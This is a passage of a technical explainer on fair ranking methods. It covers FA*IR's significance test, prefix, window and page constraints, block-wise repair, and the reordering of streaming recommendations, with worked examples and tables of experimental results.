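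FA*IR provably minimizes the selection loss among all lists that pass the test and keep each group in score order. Among the lists that achieve this minimum, it also minimizes the ordering loss. The proof relies on the fact that, when each group is in score order, the number of protected candidates in the list determines exactly who is in it. It also relies on FA*IR putting a protected candidate above a higher-scoring one only when the table requires it, so any list with fewer such cases would fail the test.

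The guarantee concerns only the person with the largest loss, so two lists with the same largest loss count as equally good even if one moves many more people down. FA*IR also needs enough protected candidates. If it runs out of them, the top of the list still passes but the bottom may not.

The method takes little computation because the table depends only on the list's length, the target and α. The FAIRSEARCH software stores each table and reuses it for later searches. It comes as Python and Java libraries and as a plugin for the search engine Elasticsearch.

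### The 2017 experiments

Zehlike and colleagues tested FA*IR on German credit ratings, US school test scores, the XING profiles and US data from COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. For COMPAS, they ranked the 1,000 people least likely to reoffend, who might be considered for a pardon or a shorter sentence. COMPAS gives African Americans higher risk scores, and critics have accused it of racial discrimination. African Americans made up 51% of the pool but only 25% of the top 1,000 by score.

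The table shows the five experiments in which FA*IR raised the group's share. NDCG is discounted cumulative gain divided by the highest possible value, so the ranking by score alone has an NDCG of 1. The last column shows the number of places lost by the person with the largest ordering loss.

| Data and protected group | Places | Target | Share by score alone | Share with FA*IR | NDCG | Places lost |
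|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African Americans | 1,000 | 50% | 25% | 46% | 0.9858 | 319 |
| COMPAS, men | 1,000 | 80% | 73% | 77% | 1.0000 | 161 |
| Credit, under 25 | 100 | 20% | 9% | 15% | 0.9983 | 7 |
| Credit, under 35 | 100 | 60% | 24% | 50% | 0.9913 | 30 |
| School tests, women | 1,500 | 60% | 49% | 57% | 0.9996 | 365 |

In the first experiment, FA*IR almost doubled the share of African Americans while NDCG fell by little more than 1%. But NDCG gives most of its weight to the top places, which changed little, so it barely drops when someone falls 319 places. It is also calculated as if the scores were correct, although the reason for changing the ranking is that they might not be.

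All five shares are below the target. FA*IR adds lower-scoring protected candidates only until the list passes. In the first experiment, the corrected table requires 463 protected candidates in 1,000 places, which matches the 46% in FA*IR's list. In the credit experiment with people under 25, the result of 15 in 100 matches the uncorrected minimum. This is one of the combinations for which the 2017 method had no corrected threshold.

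Zehlike and colleagues compared FA*IR with an older method that adjusts the protected group's scores so that their distribution matches everyone else's. In the first experiment, the older method brought the group's share to 51%, with an NDCG of 0.9779 and a largest drop of 393 places. FA*IR's losses there were smaller, partly because it raised the group's share less. On the school tests, the largest drop was smaller under the older method, at 241 places compared with 365 under FA*IR. In the three XING searches, the ranking by a score based on experience, education and profile views already passed FA*IR's test, so FA*IR changed nothing.

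### More than one protected group

The 2017 test handles one protected group at a time, a limit that *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) also points out. *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022) explains why running it once per group doesn't work. Suppose young white applicants and old black applicants for credit each have a 30% target. Both groups need their first member by place 7, and nothing determines which of them gets that place. Pooling the two groups with a 60% target also fails, because the higher-scoring group can fill most of the quota.

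With multiple protected groups, the test replaces the weighted coin with a weighted die that has one side for each group. It calculates the probability that every protected group would simultaneously have at most its observed count. If this joint probability is at most α, the prefix fails.

With two protected groups and a one-third target for each, a list whose first four places include one member of the first group and none of the second has a joint probability of 5/81, or 6.2%, and fails. A list with two of the first and none of the second has 11/81, or 13.6%, and passes, as does a list with one of each, at 25.9%. Extra candidates from one group can therefore make up for having none from the other, but only through place 5. The probability of having no member of the second group in the first six places is (2/3)⁶, or 8.8%, which is too low to pass. From place 6 onwards, the list needs at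 least one member of each group, however many it has from the other.

The minimums therefore form a tree instead of a single row. Each level is a place in the ranking, and each path from the root is one acceptable way to fill the list. For example, if the first four places hold two members of the first group and none of the second, the first five must hold at least three of the first group, or at least two of the first and one of the second. FA*IR follows the branch with the highest joint probability and breaks ties at random.

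Choosing the branch with the highest-scoring candidates would lose less quality, as measured by the scores. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues reject this rule because it assumes that scores are comparable between protected groups. If the scores understate black women's ability more than white women's, the rule would keep favouring white women. As a result, the proof that the loss of quality is the smallest possible no longer holds for the multi-group version.

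The correction also becomes harder because Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues found no formula for the overall rejection probability. Their method instead generates 10,000 lists by rolling the die, counts how many fail, adjusts the threshold and rebuilds the tree. For 100 places and six protected groups this took several weeks, although each tree has to be built only once. The simulation is imprecise. In one COMPAS experiment with a single protected group, the original version accepted a list that the multi-group version changed. The 2022 paper recommends the original whenever there is only one group.

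Another COMPAS experiment shows that pooling protected groups can leave one of them out. The protected groups were people under 25 and people aged 25 to 45, and nobody under 25 was in the top 500 by score. Pooling the groups with a two-thirds target still included nobody under 25, because the older group filled the quota. The multi-group version, with a one-third target for each group, brought people under 25 into the list. It lost 0.058 in NDCG, compared with 0.0004 for the pooled version, and gave the 25-to-45 group less exposure than ranking by score alone.

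### Small pools of candidates

The lottery never runs out of protected candidates, as a real pool can. *hyperFA*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a random shuffle of the actual pool. If a conference has ten applicants, three of them protected, the chance that the first place goes to a protected applicant is 3 in 10. After one protected and one other applicant have been placed, the chance for the next place is 2 in 8. The number of protected applicants in the top places follows a hypergeometric distribution.

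The two models give nearly the same answer when the list is a small part of the pool. They start to diverge when the list covers more than about a tenth of the pool, because the shuffle then varies less, which makes a test based on it stricter. Suppose the 20 places of List D come from a pool of 40 with 12 protected candidates. A random shuffle puts three or fewer of the 12 in the top 20 only 4.1% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the lottery, so a single test at 0.1 would reject List D under the shuffle but not under the lottery.

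Cartier van Dissel and colleagues also simplify the correction for repeated tests. They shuffle the pool many times, record each shuffled list's lowest probability at any prefix, and set the threshold so that 10% of the shuffled lists fall at or below it. The same procedure works for the lottery, where it is often faster than the 2017 search.

Both models rejected a ranking of 56 students from an elite university. Students from low-income families made up 58% of the group but were under-represented almost everywhere except at the very top. In another ranking from the same university, women were over-represented overall, but roughly the bottom 30% were all men. A two-sided test based on the shuffle flagged this ranking, but the lottery model did not.

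### What the slack allows

Allowing for chance makes sense when auditing a ranking for bias, because exact minimums would reject most lists that a fair lottery produces. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies similar reasoning to intersectional subgroups, replacing fixed cut-offs with tests that adapt to each subgroup's size.

The test is weak on short lists because they contain little evidence. If a biased system fills each place with a protected candidate with probability 15%, half of the 30% target, the corrected 20-place test accepts 47% of its lists. At 100 places, the minimum is 21 protected candidates, and at most 7% of the system's lists would pass. The test is therefore least able to detect bias in the short lists that people are most likely to read to the end.

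The permitted shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the list's length, because the spread of the lottery's count around its average grows at that rate. These are the final minimums for a 50% target, using the corrected thresholds from the 2017 paper.

| Places | Corrected threshold | Minimum at the last place | Shortfall from half | Shortfall as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
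| 40 | 0.0313 | 14 | 6 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.0207 | 40 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.0096 | 463 | 37 | 3.7% |
| 1,500 | 0.0084 | 704 | 46 | 3.1% |

The shortfall FA*IR allows grows slightly faster than the square root of the list's length, because longer lists need a lower significance threshold. The shortfall shrinks as a share of the list, so the required proportion of protected candidates comes close to the target only in lists that few people would read in full.

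The slack is harder to justify when FA*IR builds the list. A fair lottery gives the group too few places in some searches and too many in others, but the average over many searches matches the target. When the scores disfavour the group, FA*IR gives it only the minimum, so the shortfall recurs in every such search. In the 2022 experiments, on a COMPAS ranking of 1,500 places with a 66% target for people of colour, lists built by random draws raised the group's exposure by an average of 25.7 on the paper's scale. The single-group version of FA*IR raised it by 18.8.

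A user can compensate by entering a higher target. With the uncorrected threshold of 0.1, the target must be about 42% to guarantee six protected candidates in 20 places. Even then, the first of them may not appear until place 5, whereas the proportional minimum for a 30% target requires one by place 4.

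## Does a list that is fair at every prefix also give each page its share?

A list that is fair at every prefix also gives each page its share if the prefix rule sets both a minimum and a maximum and the group's share of a page is a whole number. At a 30% target, the two-sided proportional rule requires exactly three protected items in the first ten places and exactly six in the first 20, so the second page of ten must hold three. A rule that sets only a minimum does not guarantee this. List C, with six protected items at places 1 to 6, meets the proportional minimum at every prefix, but its second page has none.

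### Windows and blocks as counts

Let C(*j*) be the number of protected items in the first *j* places. The number in any run of places is then the difference between two such counts, so all three constraints are bounds on C:

```
prefix    min(j) ≤ C(j) ≤ max(j)              for every j
window    b × w  ≤ C(i + w) − C(i)  ≤ a × w   for every i from 0 to N − w
block     b × s  ≤ C(q×s) − C(q×s − s) ≤ a × s   for q = 1, 2, 3, ...
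```

Here *N* is the length of the list, *w* the length of a window, *s* the length of a block, *b* the group's minimum share and *a* its maximum share. The window line is the definition that Gorantla and colleagues use, and it applies to each group separately.

A list of 20 places has 11 windows of ten places but only two blocks of ten, places 1–10 and 11–20. Both blocks are also windows, so any list that meets the window constraint also meets the block constraint for blocks of the same length. The same is true for blocks of 20 or 30 places, which divide into windows of ten. Shorter blocks may not meet the constraint. List B has three protected items in every ten consecutive places, but on a phone that shows five results per page, the first page has none.

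The block constraint does not imply the window constraint. Suppose the protected items are at places 1, 2, 3, 18, 19 and 20. Each page of ten has three protected items, but the ten-place window from place 4 to place 13 has none.

When a window constraint has an equal minimum and maximum, the first ten places fix the pattern for the whole list. Moving the window down one place drops one item and adds another, and if the count has to stay at exactly three, both items must be protected or both unprotected. Place 11 therefore has to match place 1, place 12 has to match place 2, and so on. Lists A, B and E all repeat in this way.

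### Why the window slides

As Gorantla and colleagues point out, a list that meets the window constraint still meets it when its first few items are removed, because every window in the shortened list is also a window in the original.

Prefix constraints don't guarantee that a list stays fair when its top items drop out. If the first six people in List C take other jobs, the remaining 14 names include nobody from the protected group. A two-sided rule reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A list with protected items at places 1, 4, 7, 14, 17 and 20 meets both proportional bounds at every prefix. If its first seven items drop out, the next protected item is in seventh place, and the new first page has two protected items instead of three.

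The guarantee holds only when the candidates who leave form an unbroken run from the top of the list. If only the two protected candidates at places 4 and 7 of List A take other jobs, the first ten remaining names include only one protected candidate, even though List A met the window constraint. A recruiter whose candidates leave one at a time would need to apply the rule again to the remaining candidates.

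Gorantla and colleagues' algorithm enforces bounds on short blocks, so it meets bounds on windows only approximately. Any window consists of some whole blocks and parts of at most two others, and the error comes from those partial blocks. This works well for long windows. Suppose the protected group should have 20% to 40% of the places and everyone else 60% to 80%. The theorem then requires blocks of 11 places, and in windows of 110 places it guarantees the protected group between 16% and 48%. In windows of 22 places or fewer, the guaranteed minimum is zero, so a site that wants three protected items in every ten consecutive places can't rely on this theorem.

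### Six rules applied to the five lists

The table applies six rules to the example lists, with a 30% target and pages and windows of ten places.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least six protected items in the top 20 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Proportional minimum at every prefix | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Proportional minimum and maximum at every prefix | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass |
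| FA*IR's test, uncorrected, α = 0.1 | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| At least three on each page | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| At least three in every ten consecutive places | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

List B fails exactly the rules that check prefixes. List C passes the rules that set only a minimum for each prefix. It fails the page rule, and it fails the window rule from place 5 onwards because places 5 to 14 have only two protected items. List D passes only FA*IR's test, which allows for chance. Only one of List D's 11 windows, places 7 to 16, has three protected items.

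Each of the six rules gives List A and List E the same result, although every protected item is three places higher in List E. The page rule and the window rule also agree on all five lists, but a list with protected items at places 1, 2, 3, 18, 19 and 20 passes the page rule and fails the window rule.

### From prefixes to pages and windows

Under the two-sided proportional rule, C(*j*) always differs from *p* × *j* by less than one. The number of protected items in the *w* places after place *i* is C(*i* + *w*) − C(*i*), so it differs from *p* × *w* by less than two. At 30%, any ten consecutive places must therefore have two, three or four protected items.

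This holds for runs of every length, whereas a window constraint is set for one length. Any seven consecutive places must have more than 2.1 − 2 = 0.1 protected items, so they have at least one. A reader who starts in the middle of the list therefore passes at most six places before reaching a protected item. With a window constraint of three in ten, the reader may pass seven, as in List B.

If the group's share of a page isn't a whole number, the two-sided rule no longer determines the count on each page. With pages of eight places and a 30% target, the group's share is 2.4 places per page. The first eight places may have three protected items and the first 16 may have four, which leaves one for the second page. A page rule that rounds 2.4 down would require at least two.

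The one-sided rule allows much longer gaps between protected items, because it counts items near the top towards the minimums further down. If the first *m* places all go to the protected group, the next protected item need not appear until place (*m* + 1)/*p*, rounded up. List C starts with six protected items, so the next need not appear until place 24. If a list starts with ten, the next need not appear until place 37, so the second and third pages can both have no protected items.

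Under a prefix rule, someone who reads from the top will have seen at least the group's share wherever they stop. The rule gives no such guarantee to readers who open page two directly or return to a feed partway down. It also allows the mix of groups to differ greatly from one page to the next.

A page minimum can also disadvantage the group it is meant to help. Suppose the six protected items in List C are the only ones available and have the six highest scores. The page rule then moves three of them from page one to page two, where fewer people will see them. If the pool had more protected candidates, three of the others could fill the places on page two, and the top six could stay where they are. Whoever sets a page minimum for a list like C therefore needs to know how many protected candidates there are.

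### From pages to prefixes

A page rule leaves the order within each page free, so the worst case for a reader who starts at the top is a page with all its protected items at the bottom. On a page of *s* places with a share of *p*, the first (1 − *p*) × *s* places then have none, when a proportional share would be:

```
largest shortfall = p × (1 − p) × s

30% target, 10 places:   0.3 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.1
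30% target, 20 places:   0.3 × 0.7 × 20 = 4.2
50% target, 10 places:   0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5
```

If the group's share of a page is a whole number, the shortfall can't grow from page to page, because the group has at least its full share by the end of each page. List B reaches the maximum of 2.1 after seven places and again after 17.

A window constraint of the same length has the same worst case, because List B also satisfies it. Sliding the window therefore doesn't improve the guarantee for readers who start at the top. It helps readers who start elsewhere by cutting the longest possible run without a group member from 14 places to seven.

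| Rule, with a 30% target | Largest shortfall for a reader starting at the top | Longest run without a protected item |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional minimum at every prefix | less than 1 | no fixed limit |
| Proportional minimum and maximum at every prefix | less than 1 | 6 places |
| Three on each page of ten | 2.1 | 14 places |
| Three in every ten consecutive places | 2.1 | 7 places |

Software that enforces a page rule can easily produce something like List B. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that first decides which items go in which block and then sorts each block by score. Sorting doesn't break the page rule, because the order within a block doesn't affect the block's count. But if the scores put the protected group's items below everyone else's, which is when someone is most likely to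 want a fairness rule, sorting moves those items to the bottom of every page.

### One list that meets every rule

One list can satisfy the prefix, window and block rules together, at least when the group's share of a page is a whole number. Such a list starts with a page that meets the two-sided prefix rule and repeats that page's pattern of protected and unprotected places on every later page. Each completed page adds exactly the group's share, so the prefix counts stay within one item of the target. Because the pattern repeats after each page, every page-length window also has the same count. Lists A and E are built this way.

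For a 50% target, the simplest list that is fair at every prefix alternates between the two groups. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026), which ranks items by score and seeks fairness across a continuous attribute such as age, uses this as a baseline. It splits the items at the median of the attribute, sorts each half by score and takes items from each half in turn, so every run of even length is exactly half and half. The paper also compares two established methods, DetConstSort and FA*IR. DetConstSort sets a minimum for every group at every prefix, so if every group's share of a page is a whole number, each page has exactly those shares. FA*IR sets a minimum for only one group, so a list can pass its test and still have no members of that group on the second page.

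Repeating a fixed pattern on each page leaves an algorithm far fewer lists from which to pick the best-scoring one. The two-sided prefix rule at 30% allows 56 patterns for each of the first two pages, which makes 3,136 combinations. If the second page has to repeat the first page's pattern, only 56 are left.

### What "block" means in different papers

Researchers use "block" in at least three senses, and a list that is fair in one sense can be unfair in another.

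A block is usually a separate run of places, such as a page. Gorantla and colleagues (2023) give the general form, in which blocks can have different lengths and each has its own minimum and maximum for every group. These limits can require equal representation, where each of two groups gets half of every block. They can also express a version of the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for detecting discrimination in hiring, by requiring each group's minimum to be at least four-fifths of every other group's maximum. On a page of 10 with two groups, only an even split satisfies that requirement, because 4 is less than four-fifths of 6. On a page of 20, a split of 9 and 11 also passes.

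In rank aggregation, a "block-fair" ranking meets a checkpoint constraint. Ando and Yokoi still used the word this way in July 2026. Their definition, taken from Chakraborty and colleagues, also exempts prefixes shorter than a given starting length. Chakraborty and colleagues call a ranking "strict-fair" if it meets the bounds at every prefix from the starting length onwards.

The checkpoint and page constraints are equivalent when the minimum and maximum shares are equal. If the first ten places have exactly three protected items and the first 20 have exactly six, each page has three. With a range of shares, the page constraint is stricter. If the group may have between 20% and 40% of the places, a list with four protected items on page one and none on page two passes both checkpoints, because four is 40% of ten and 20% of 20. It fails the page constraint, which requires at least two on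 each page.

In the FA*IR paper, a block is the gap between one required protected candidate and the next. With a 50% target and the uncorrected threshold, FA*IR requires the first four protected candidates by places 4, 7, 9 and 12, so the blocks have lengths of 4, 3, 2 and 3. Zehlike and colleagues use the same block lengths in their 2020 note to calculate how often a fair list passes. A block in this sense doesn't need a protected candidate of its own, since three in the first four places cover the first three blocks.

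Notation can also mislead because it differs between papers. Gorantla and colleagues use α for the maximum share and β for the minimum in their window definition, while Chakraborty and colleagues do the reverse. In the FA*IR paper, α is the significance level. The meaning of "window" varies too. The 2023 paper on sampling fair rankings describes its non-overlapping blocks as pages or as windows in a scrollable feed.

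### Can rules for separate blocks protect the top of the list?

A rule that treats each block separately can leave a group out of the top of the list. Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2025) argue this in *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* for rankings with ties, where items that share a rank form a "bucket". Suppose three of six items are protected, the target is 50%, and each bucket has one item. Half of one item is 0.5, so the rounded minimum for each bucket is zero and the maximum is one. A ranking that puts all three unprotected items first then satisfies the rule in every bucket.

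One solution is to apply the bounds to the first bucket, then to the first two together, then to the first three, and so on. This is a prefix constraint that skips the points inside a tie, where the order has no meaning. The first two places must then include exactly one protected item. If the first two buckets hold three items in total, one or two of them may be protected, since half of three is 1.5.

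The objection is strongest for very small blocks, whose minimums can round down to zero. At a 30% target, this happens with blocks of three places or fewer, and the group could then be missing from the whole list. The objection also applies to pages of ten, though less severely. The minimum of three limits the group's absence at the top to seven places, but a reader who looks at only five results could still see none of the group.

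Bounds that vary from block to block avoid the problem. Gorantla and colleagues (2023) prove that if some list satisfies a prefix constraint, constraints on blocks of two places can reproduce it to within one item. They take a list that satisfies the prefix constraint, count each group's items in places 1–2, 3–4 and so on, and require those counts in each block. Any list with the same counts has the same group totals after every second place, so each total can differ by at most one item in between.

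This method, applied to List A, requires one protected item in each of the pairs 3–4, 7–8, 9–10, 13–14, 17–18 and 19–20, and none in the other pairs. The protected items could then be at places 4, 8, 10, 14, 18 and 20. That list is one item short of the proportional minimum at places 7 and 17 and meets it everywhere else.

The required counts again reduce flexibility. They allow only 64 patterns of protected and unprotected places, with two options for each of the six pairs, compared with 3,136 under the two-sided prefix rule. The person setting the rule also has to choose the original list before knowing which pattern would suit the scores best. So block constraints can protect the top of a list, but the usual practice of giving every block the same percentage doesn't make use of this.

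### Repairing a list one block at a time

Enforcing a block constraint from the top down can push the remaining imbalance to the bottom. *RAGUEL* (Haldar, Cunningham and Ferhatosmanoglu, 2022) presents a method for lists such as loan applicants, where each person can move up by changing something, such as asking for a smaller loan. The method looks for the easiest changes that would give each group its share of the list and make moving up about equally hard for both groups.

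In one example, four rejected applicants are on a waiting list in the order Abdul, Bogdan, Chiara and Diana. If the bank treats all four as one block, the block is balanced, with two men and two others. If the bank offers the first two a lower interest rate, the blocks have two people each, and the first block has only men. Chiara could move into the first block by asking for $550 less. The same list therefore passes or fails depending on the size of the blocks.

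The block version of RAGUEL starts with the top block. If the protected group's share there is outside the permitted range, the method moves the block's lowest-ranked person into the next block and brings up the highest-ranked suitable person from there, making any other changes this requires. It repeats this until the block passes, then goes on to the next. Nobody can move by more than one block, and if no feasible change exists, the method leaves the block as it is.

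Haldar and colleagues tested this on 30,000 credit card customers, with marital status as the protected attribute. The tolerance is a fraction of the group's overall share, so for a group with 30% of the records, a tolerance of one third allows 20% to 40% in each block. The table shows how many blocks were outside the permitted range before and after the repair.

| Tolerance | 20 blocks, before | 20 blocks, after | 35 blocks, before | 35 blocks, after |
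|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 1/5 | 10 | 2 | 19 | 5 |
| 1/8 | 9 | 5 | 21 | 11 |

With the two looser tolerances, the repair fixed almost every block. At the strictest tolerance, more than half of the blocks that started outside the range were still outside it. In the 20-block case, the five blocks still outside the range were mostly at the bottom of the list, and the last block was further from the target than before the repair.

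A stricter tolerance should flag at least as many blocks as a looser one, but the count before the repair falls from ten to nine between the last two rows. If all the tests with 20 blocks started from the same list, one of these figures must be wrong. The exact numbers may therefore be unreliable, though the concentration at the bottom has a simple explanation.

The repair only moves people between blocks, so the total number of protected people stays the same. Suppose five blocks of 100 people include 150 protected people in total, and the tolerance of one eighth allows between 27 and 33 in each block. If the first four blocks each stop at 27, they hold 108, and the other 42 end up in the last block. That is far above the maximum, but there is no later block to take the surplus. Haldar and colleagues add that a looser tolerance helps by leaving slightly unbalanced early blocks alone, so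 fewer people have to move down the list.

How much this matters depends on what the blocks are. Few readers reach the last page of search results, so an imbalance there does less harm than one on the first page. But if the blocks are interest rate brackets, every applicant is in one of them, and too many protected applicants in the last block means that the group pays the highest rate disproportionately often. A lender could reduce the problem by aiming for the exact share in each block instead of the edge of the permitted range. In the example with five blocks, that would put 30 protected applicants in every block.

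## How are block constraints applied to a continuous stream?

A news feed has no end, so a rule for it must specify which items count at any moment. Ghosh and colleagues use a stream window, which holds a fixed number of the most recent items. Each new item replaces the oldest one in the window. They divide the window into equal blocks, such as pages, and multiply each group's target share by the block size. They round the result down to get the group's minimum count in every block and up to get its maximum. The window is fair if every block meets both limits for every group.

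In their video platform example, with three pages of five recommendations, the creators come from three groups, C, A and H (Caucasian, Asian and Hispanic). The limits for two sets of target shares are:

| Group | First target | Items per page | Second target | Items per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30% | 1 or 2 | 50% | 2 or 3 |
| A | 30% | 1 or 2 | 20% | 1 |
| H | 40% | 2 | 30% | 1 or 2 |

### Checking a window with running counts

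Each new item shifts every block by one place, so a simple program would have to recount the whole window every time. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by storing running counts for every group but one.

```
items      1 to 5        |  6 to 10       |  11 to 15
group      C  C  A  H  H |  C  A  C  H  H |  A  A  C  H  H
C so far   1  2  2  2  2 |  3  3  4  4  4 |  4  4  5  5  5
A so far   0  0  1  1  1 |  1  2  2  2  2 |  3  4  4  4  4
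```

The check reads only the columns at the ends of blocks. Between items 10 and 15, the count of C rises from 4 to 5 and the count of A from 2 to 4, so the third page has one C, two A and two H items. This page meets the first target but fails the second, which requires at least two C items and exactly one A. Checking a window of 1,000 items in blocks of 25 takes at most 40 such comparisons, because the check stops at the first unfair block.

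When the window moves, the program deletes the first column and adds one at the end. The remaining columns still count the item that left, so the check must also subtract that item from the first block's counts. The pseudocode in the paper omits this step. After one move, the first block contains items 2 to 6, which are two C, one A and two H. The pseudocode would count three C, one A and one H and wrongly reject the block under the first target.

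### Reading a few items ahead

The platform may be able to make an unfair window fair by reordering its items. Under the second target, however, the three pages need at least six C items in total and the window has only five, so no order works. The system then pauses its output and reads a few more items, which Ghosh and colleagues call landmark items. The operator chooses how many to read, and so how long a delay to accept.

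The paper's test for whether reordering can work compares each group's total only with the minimums, but it should also check the maximums. A window with six C, six A and three H items meets every minimum under the second target, but the three pages can hold only three A items in total.

In the example, the system reads five more items, which brings the supply to six C, seven A and seven H. A block of five can start at any of the first 16 places, so there are 16 blocks to make fair. Two combinations meet the second target: two C, one A and two H, or three C, one A and one H. For the first combination, the method works as follows:

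1. Count the complete blocks that the supply allows. There are enough C items for three blocks, enough A for seven and enough H for three, so the answer is three.
2. Find which of the leftover items fit into a partial block. After three blocks, four A items and one H remain, and a block can use one of each.
3. Start the pattern with those items, A H, and complete it with C C H.
4. Repeat the pattern three times, add the partial block and put everything else at the end.

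```
places 1-5      A H C C H
places 6-10     A H C C H
places 11-15    A H C C H
places 16-20    A H, then the leftover A A A
```

The first 17 items contain 13 runs of five, all fair. The three runs that reach into the final A items are unfair. All three pages are fair in the current window and the next two, but the last page is unfair in the three windows after that. The other combination, with three C items per block, allows only two complete blocks and gives eight fair runs.

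No other order gives more than 13 fair blocks. Places 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20 cannot all be fair, because they would need eight C items. Each fair block has exactly one A, so if only one of the four is unfair, it has four A items. The blocks that start one and two places closer to the middle of the list each keep at least two of those A items, so they are unfair too, which makes three. If two of the four are unfair, they have five A items between them, so one has at least three, and shifting that block by one place gives a third unfair block.

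Ghosh and colleagues prove that their method always finds the maximum. It also matched a search of every possible order, which became impractical beyond 24 items.

The method can also mix the two permitted combinations. With seven C, eight A and five H items, it builds two blocks with two C items each, then one with three. This uses all the C and H items, gives 12 fair runs and leaves four A items over.

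Reordering can't make up for a lasting shortage. If every 20 arrivals include six C items, seven A and seven H, the C items are enough for only three fair blocks, and four A items and one H are left over. This surplus grows with every batch, so the platform eventually has to drop some items or show unfair blocks.

### Every run of five becomes a block

If the stream window advances one item at a time, its blocks soon start at every possible position. With blocks of five, requiring fair blocks in every stream window therefore means requiring a fair count in every run of five consecutive items, which is a window constraint of length five. The length of the stream window does not affect the rule. With blocks of 25, for example, a stream window of 1,000 items sets the same condition as one of 50, although the longer window gives the reordering method more items to work with.

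Whether every five consecutive items have to be fair depends on how the platform's pages change. If each new item pushes the others along by one place, the page boundaries shift, and a visitor may see any five consecutive items as a page. If the platform fills a page and then leaves it alone, the window can advance a page at a time, so only the separate pages have to be fair, and each can have its own pattern.

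If the window moves one item at a time and each group's share of it is a whole number of items, the group labels must repeat in a cycle, as they do in a fixed list whose windows must all have the same counts. With targets of 40% C, 20% A and 40% H, for example, every run of five items must contain two C, one A and two H. The platform can choose any of 30 patterns for the first five items, and that choice determines the group of every later item.

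A single group can be locked in this way even if the others are not. Under the second target in the video example, every run of five must contain exactly one A item, so an A item appears in every fifth place, while C and H can still vary. The platform can choose which A item to show, but it must have one available each time.

### What rounding lets through

Rounding gives the platform more freedom, but in small blocks it can leave a group permanently below its target. Take the first target, 30% C, 30% A and 40% H, and repeat this page forever:

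```
C A A H H   C A A H H   C A A H H   ...
```

Every run of five has one C, two A and two H items, so every block passes. But C has 20% of the places and A has 40%, although both have a target of 30%. A count over 15 items would reject this stream, because C has only three items and 30% of 15 is 4.5, so it needs four or five. Smaller blocks are therefore not always stricter, though they might seem to be because Ghosh and colleagues treat fairness for the whole window as the special case in which the window is a single block.

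The lowest share that a group can have indefinitely is its rounded-down minimum divided by the block size.

| Block size | 30% target | 12% target | 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| 25 | 28% | 12% | 4% |
| 100 | 30% | 12% | 5% |

Because minimums are rounded down, a group with a 5% target has a minimum of zero in blocks of ten and could disappear from the stream without breaking the rule. Blocks must have at least 20 items to guarantee the group a place. Larger blocks don't always guarantee a larger share. A 30% target guarantees three places in a block of ten, or 30%, but only seven in a block of 25, or 28%, because 7.5 rounds down to seven.

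Ghosh and colleagues suggest that some applications could add a tolerance, but their formula multiplies both the minimum and the maximum by the same factor. With a factor of one half and the first target, a page of five could have at most one item from each group, so no page could be filled. To work, a tolerance has to lower the minimum and raise the maximum.

### How well did reordering work?

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on stored data replayed as a stream. The table shows the percentage of blocks that were fair before and after reordering.

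| Data and attribute | Window | Block size | Extra items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions, five age bands | 200 | 25 | 100 | 0% | 62% |
| Hospital admissions, five age bands | 1,000 | 25 | 100 | 8% | 95% |
| Hospital admissions, five age bands | 2,000 | 25 | 100 | 1% | 93% |
| Tweets, five levels of sentiment | 1,000 | 25 | 500 | 0% | 32% |
| Tweets, five levels of sentiment | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 0% | 87% |
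| Tweets, five levels of sentiment | 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 0% | 96% |
| Films, two moods | 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 2% | 98% |
| Films, three moods | 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 0% | 99% |
| Films, five ratings | 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 0% | 21% |

The starting figures are low because the rule is very strict, and they are not evidence of bias. If five equally common groups arrive at random, a block of 25 has exactly five items from each only about 0.2% of the time. Every dataset as a whole met its target from the beginning, because the targets were the groups' proportions in that dataset.

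For tweets, larger blocks gave much better results, probably because the rounded group counts are much closer to the true proportions in a block of 250 items than in a block of 25. A block of 25 can use up a group's items noticeably faster than they arrive, and the fair stretch ends when that group runs out.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low figure for five film categories to the constraint being harder to meet with more categories. But the test with five categories used ratings, while the tests with two and three used moods. The fall from 99% to 21% could therefore come as much from the change of attribute as from the number of categories.

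The age bands are the only groups of people in the table. A fourth dataset, which the table leaves out, sorted share prices by how much they had moved. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can rearrange labels quickly and effectively, but they give little evidence of how it would perform when one group is scarce or when the targets differ from the supply.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. On a laptop, the system checked about 30,000 windows per second on average, and each check usually took less than a millisecond.

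The wait for extra items matters much more. The hospital data cover about 10,100 admissions over two years, or roughly 14 a day, so reading 100 more would take about a week. In the CoBLOC demonstration, Ghosh and colleagues only monitor the hospital stream, because reordering patients would delay treatment and violate triage rules. For film recommendations, CoBLOC also suggests how many extra items to read, based on the trade-off between the number of swaps and the share of fair blocks. In one session, the user chose ten and CoBLOC recommended five. CoBLOC assumes that items arrive in order and that their group labels are known immediately.

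### Monitoring without reordering

The monitor in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) measures group fairness as decisions are made. It estimates each group's success rate, such as the share of female applicants who get a job, and raises an alarm if the rates of two groups differ by more than a set threshold. A block rule needs only the items in the list, whereas this monitor also needs data on the people who were turned down.

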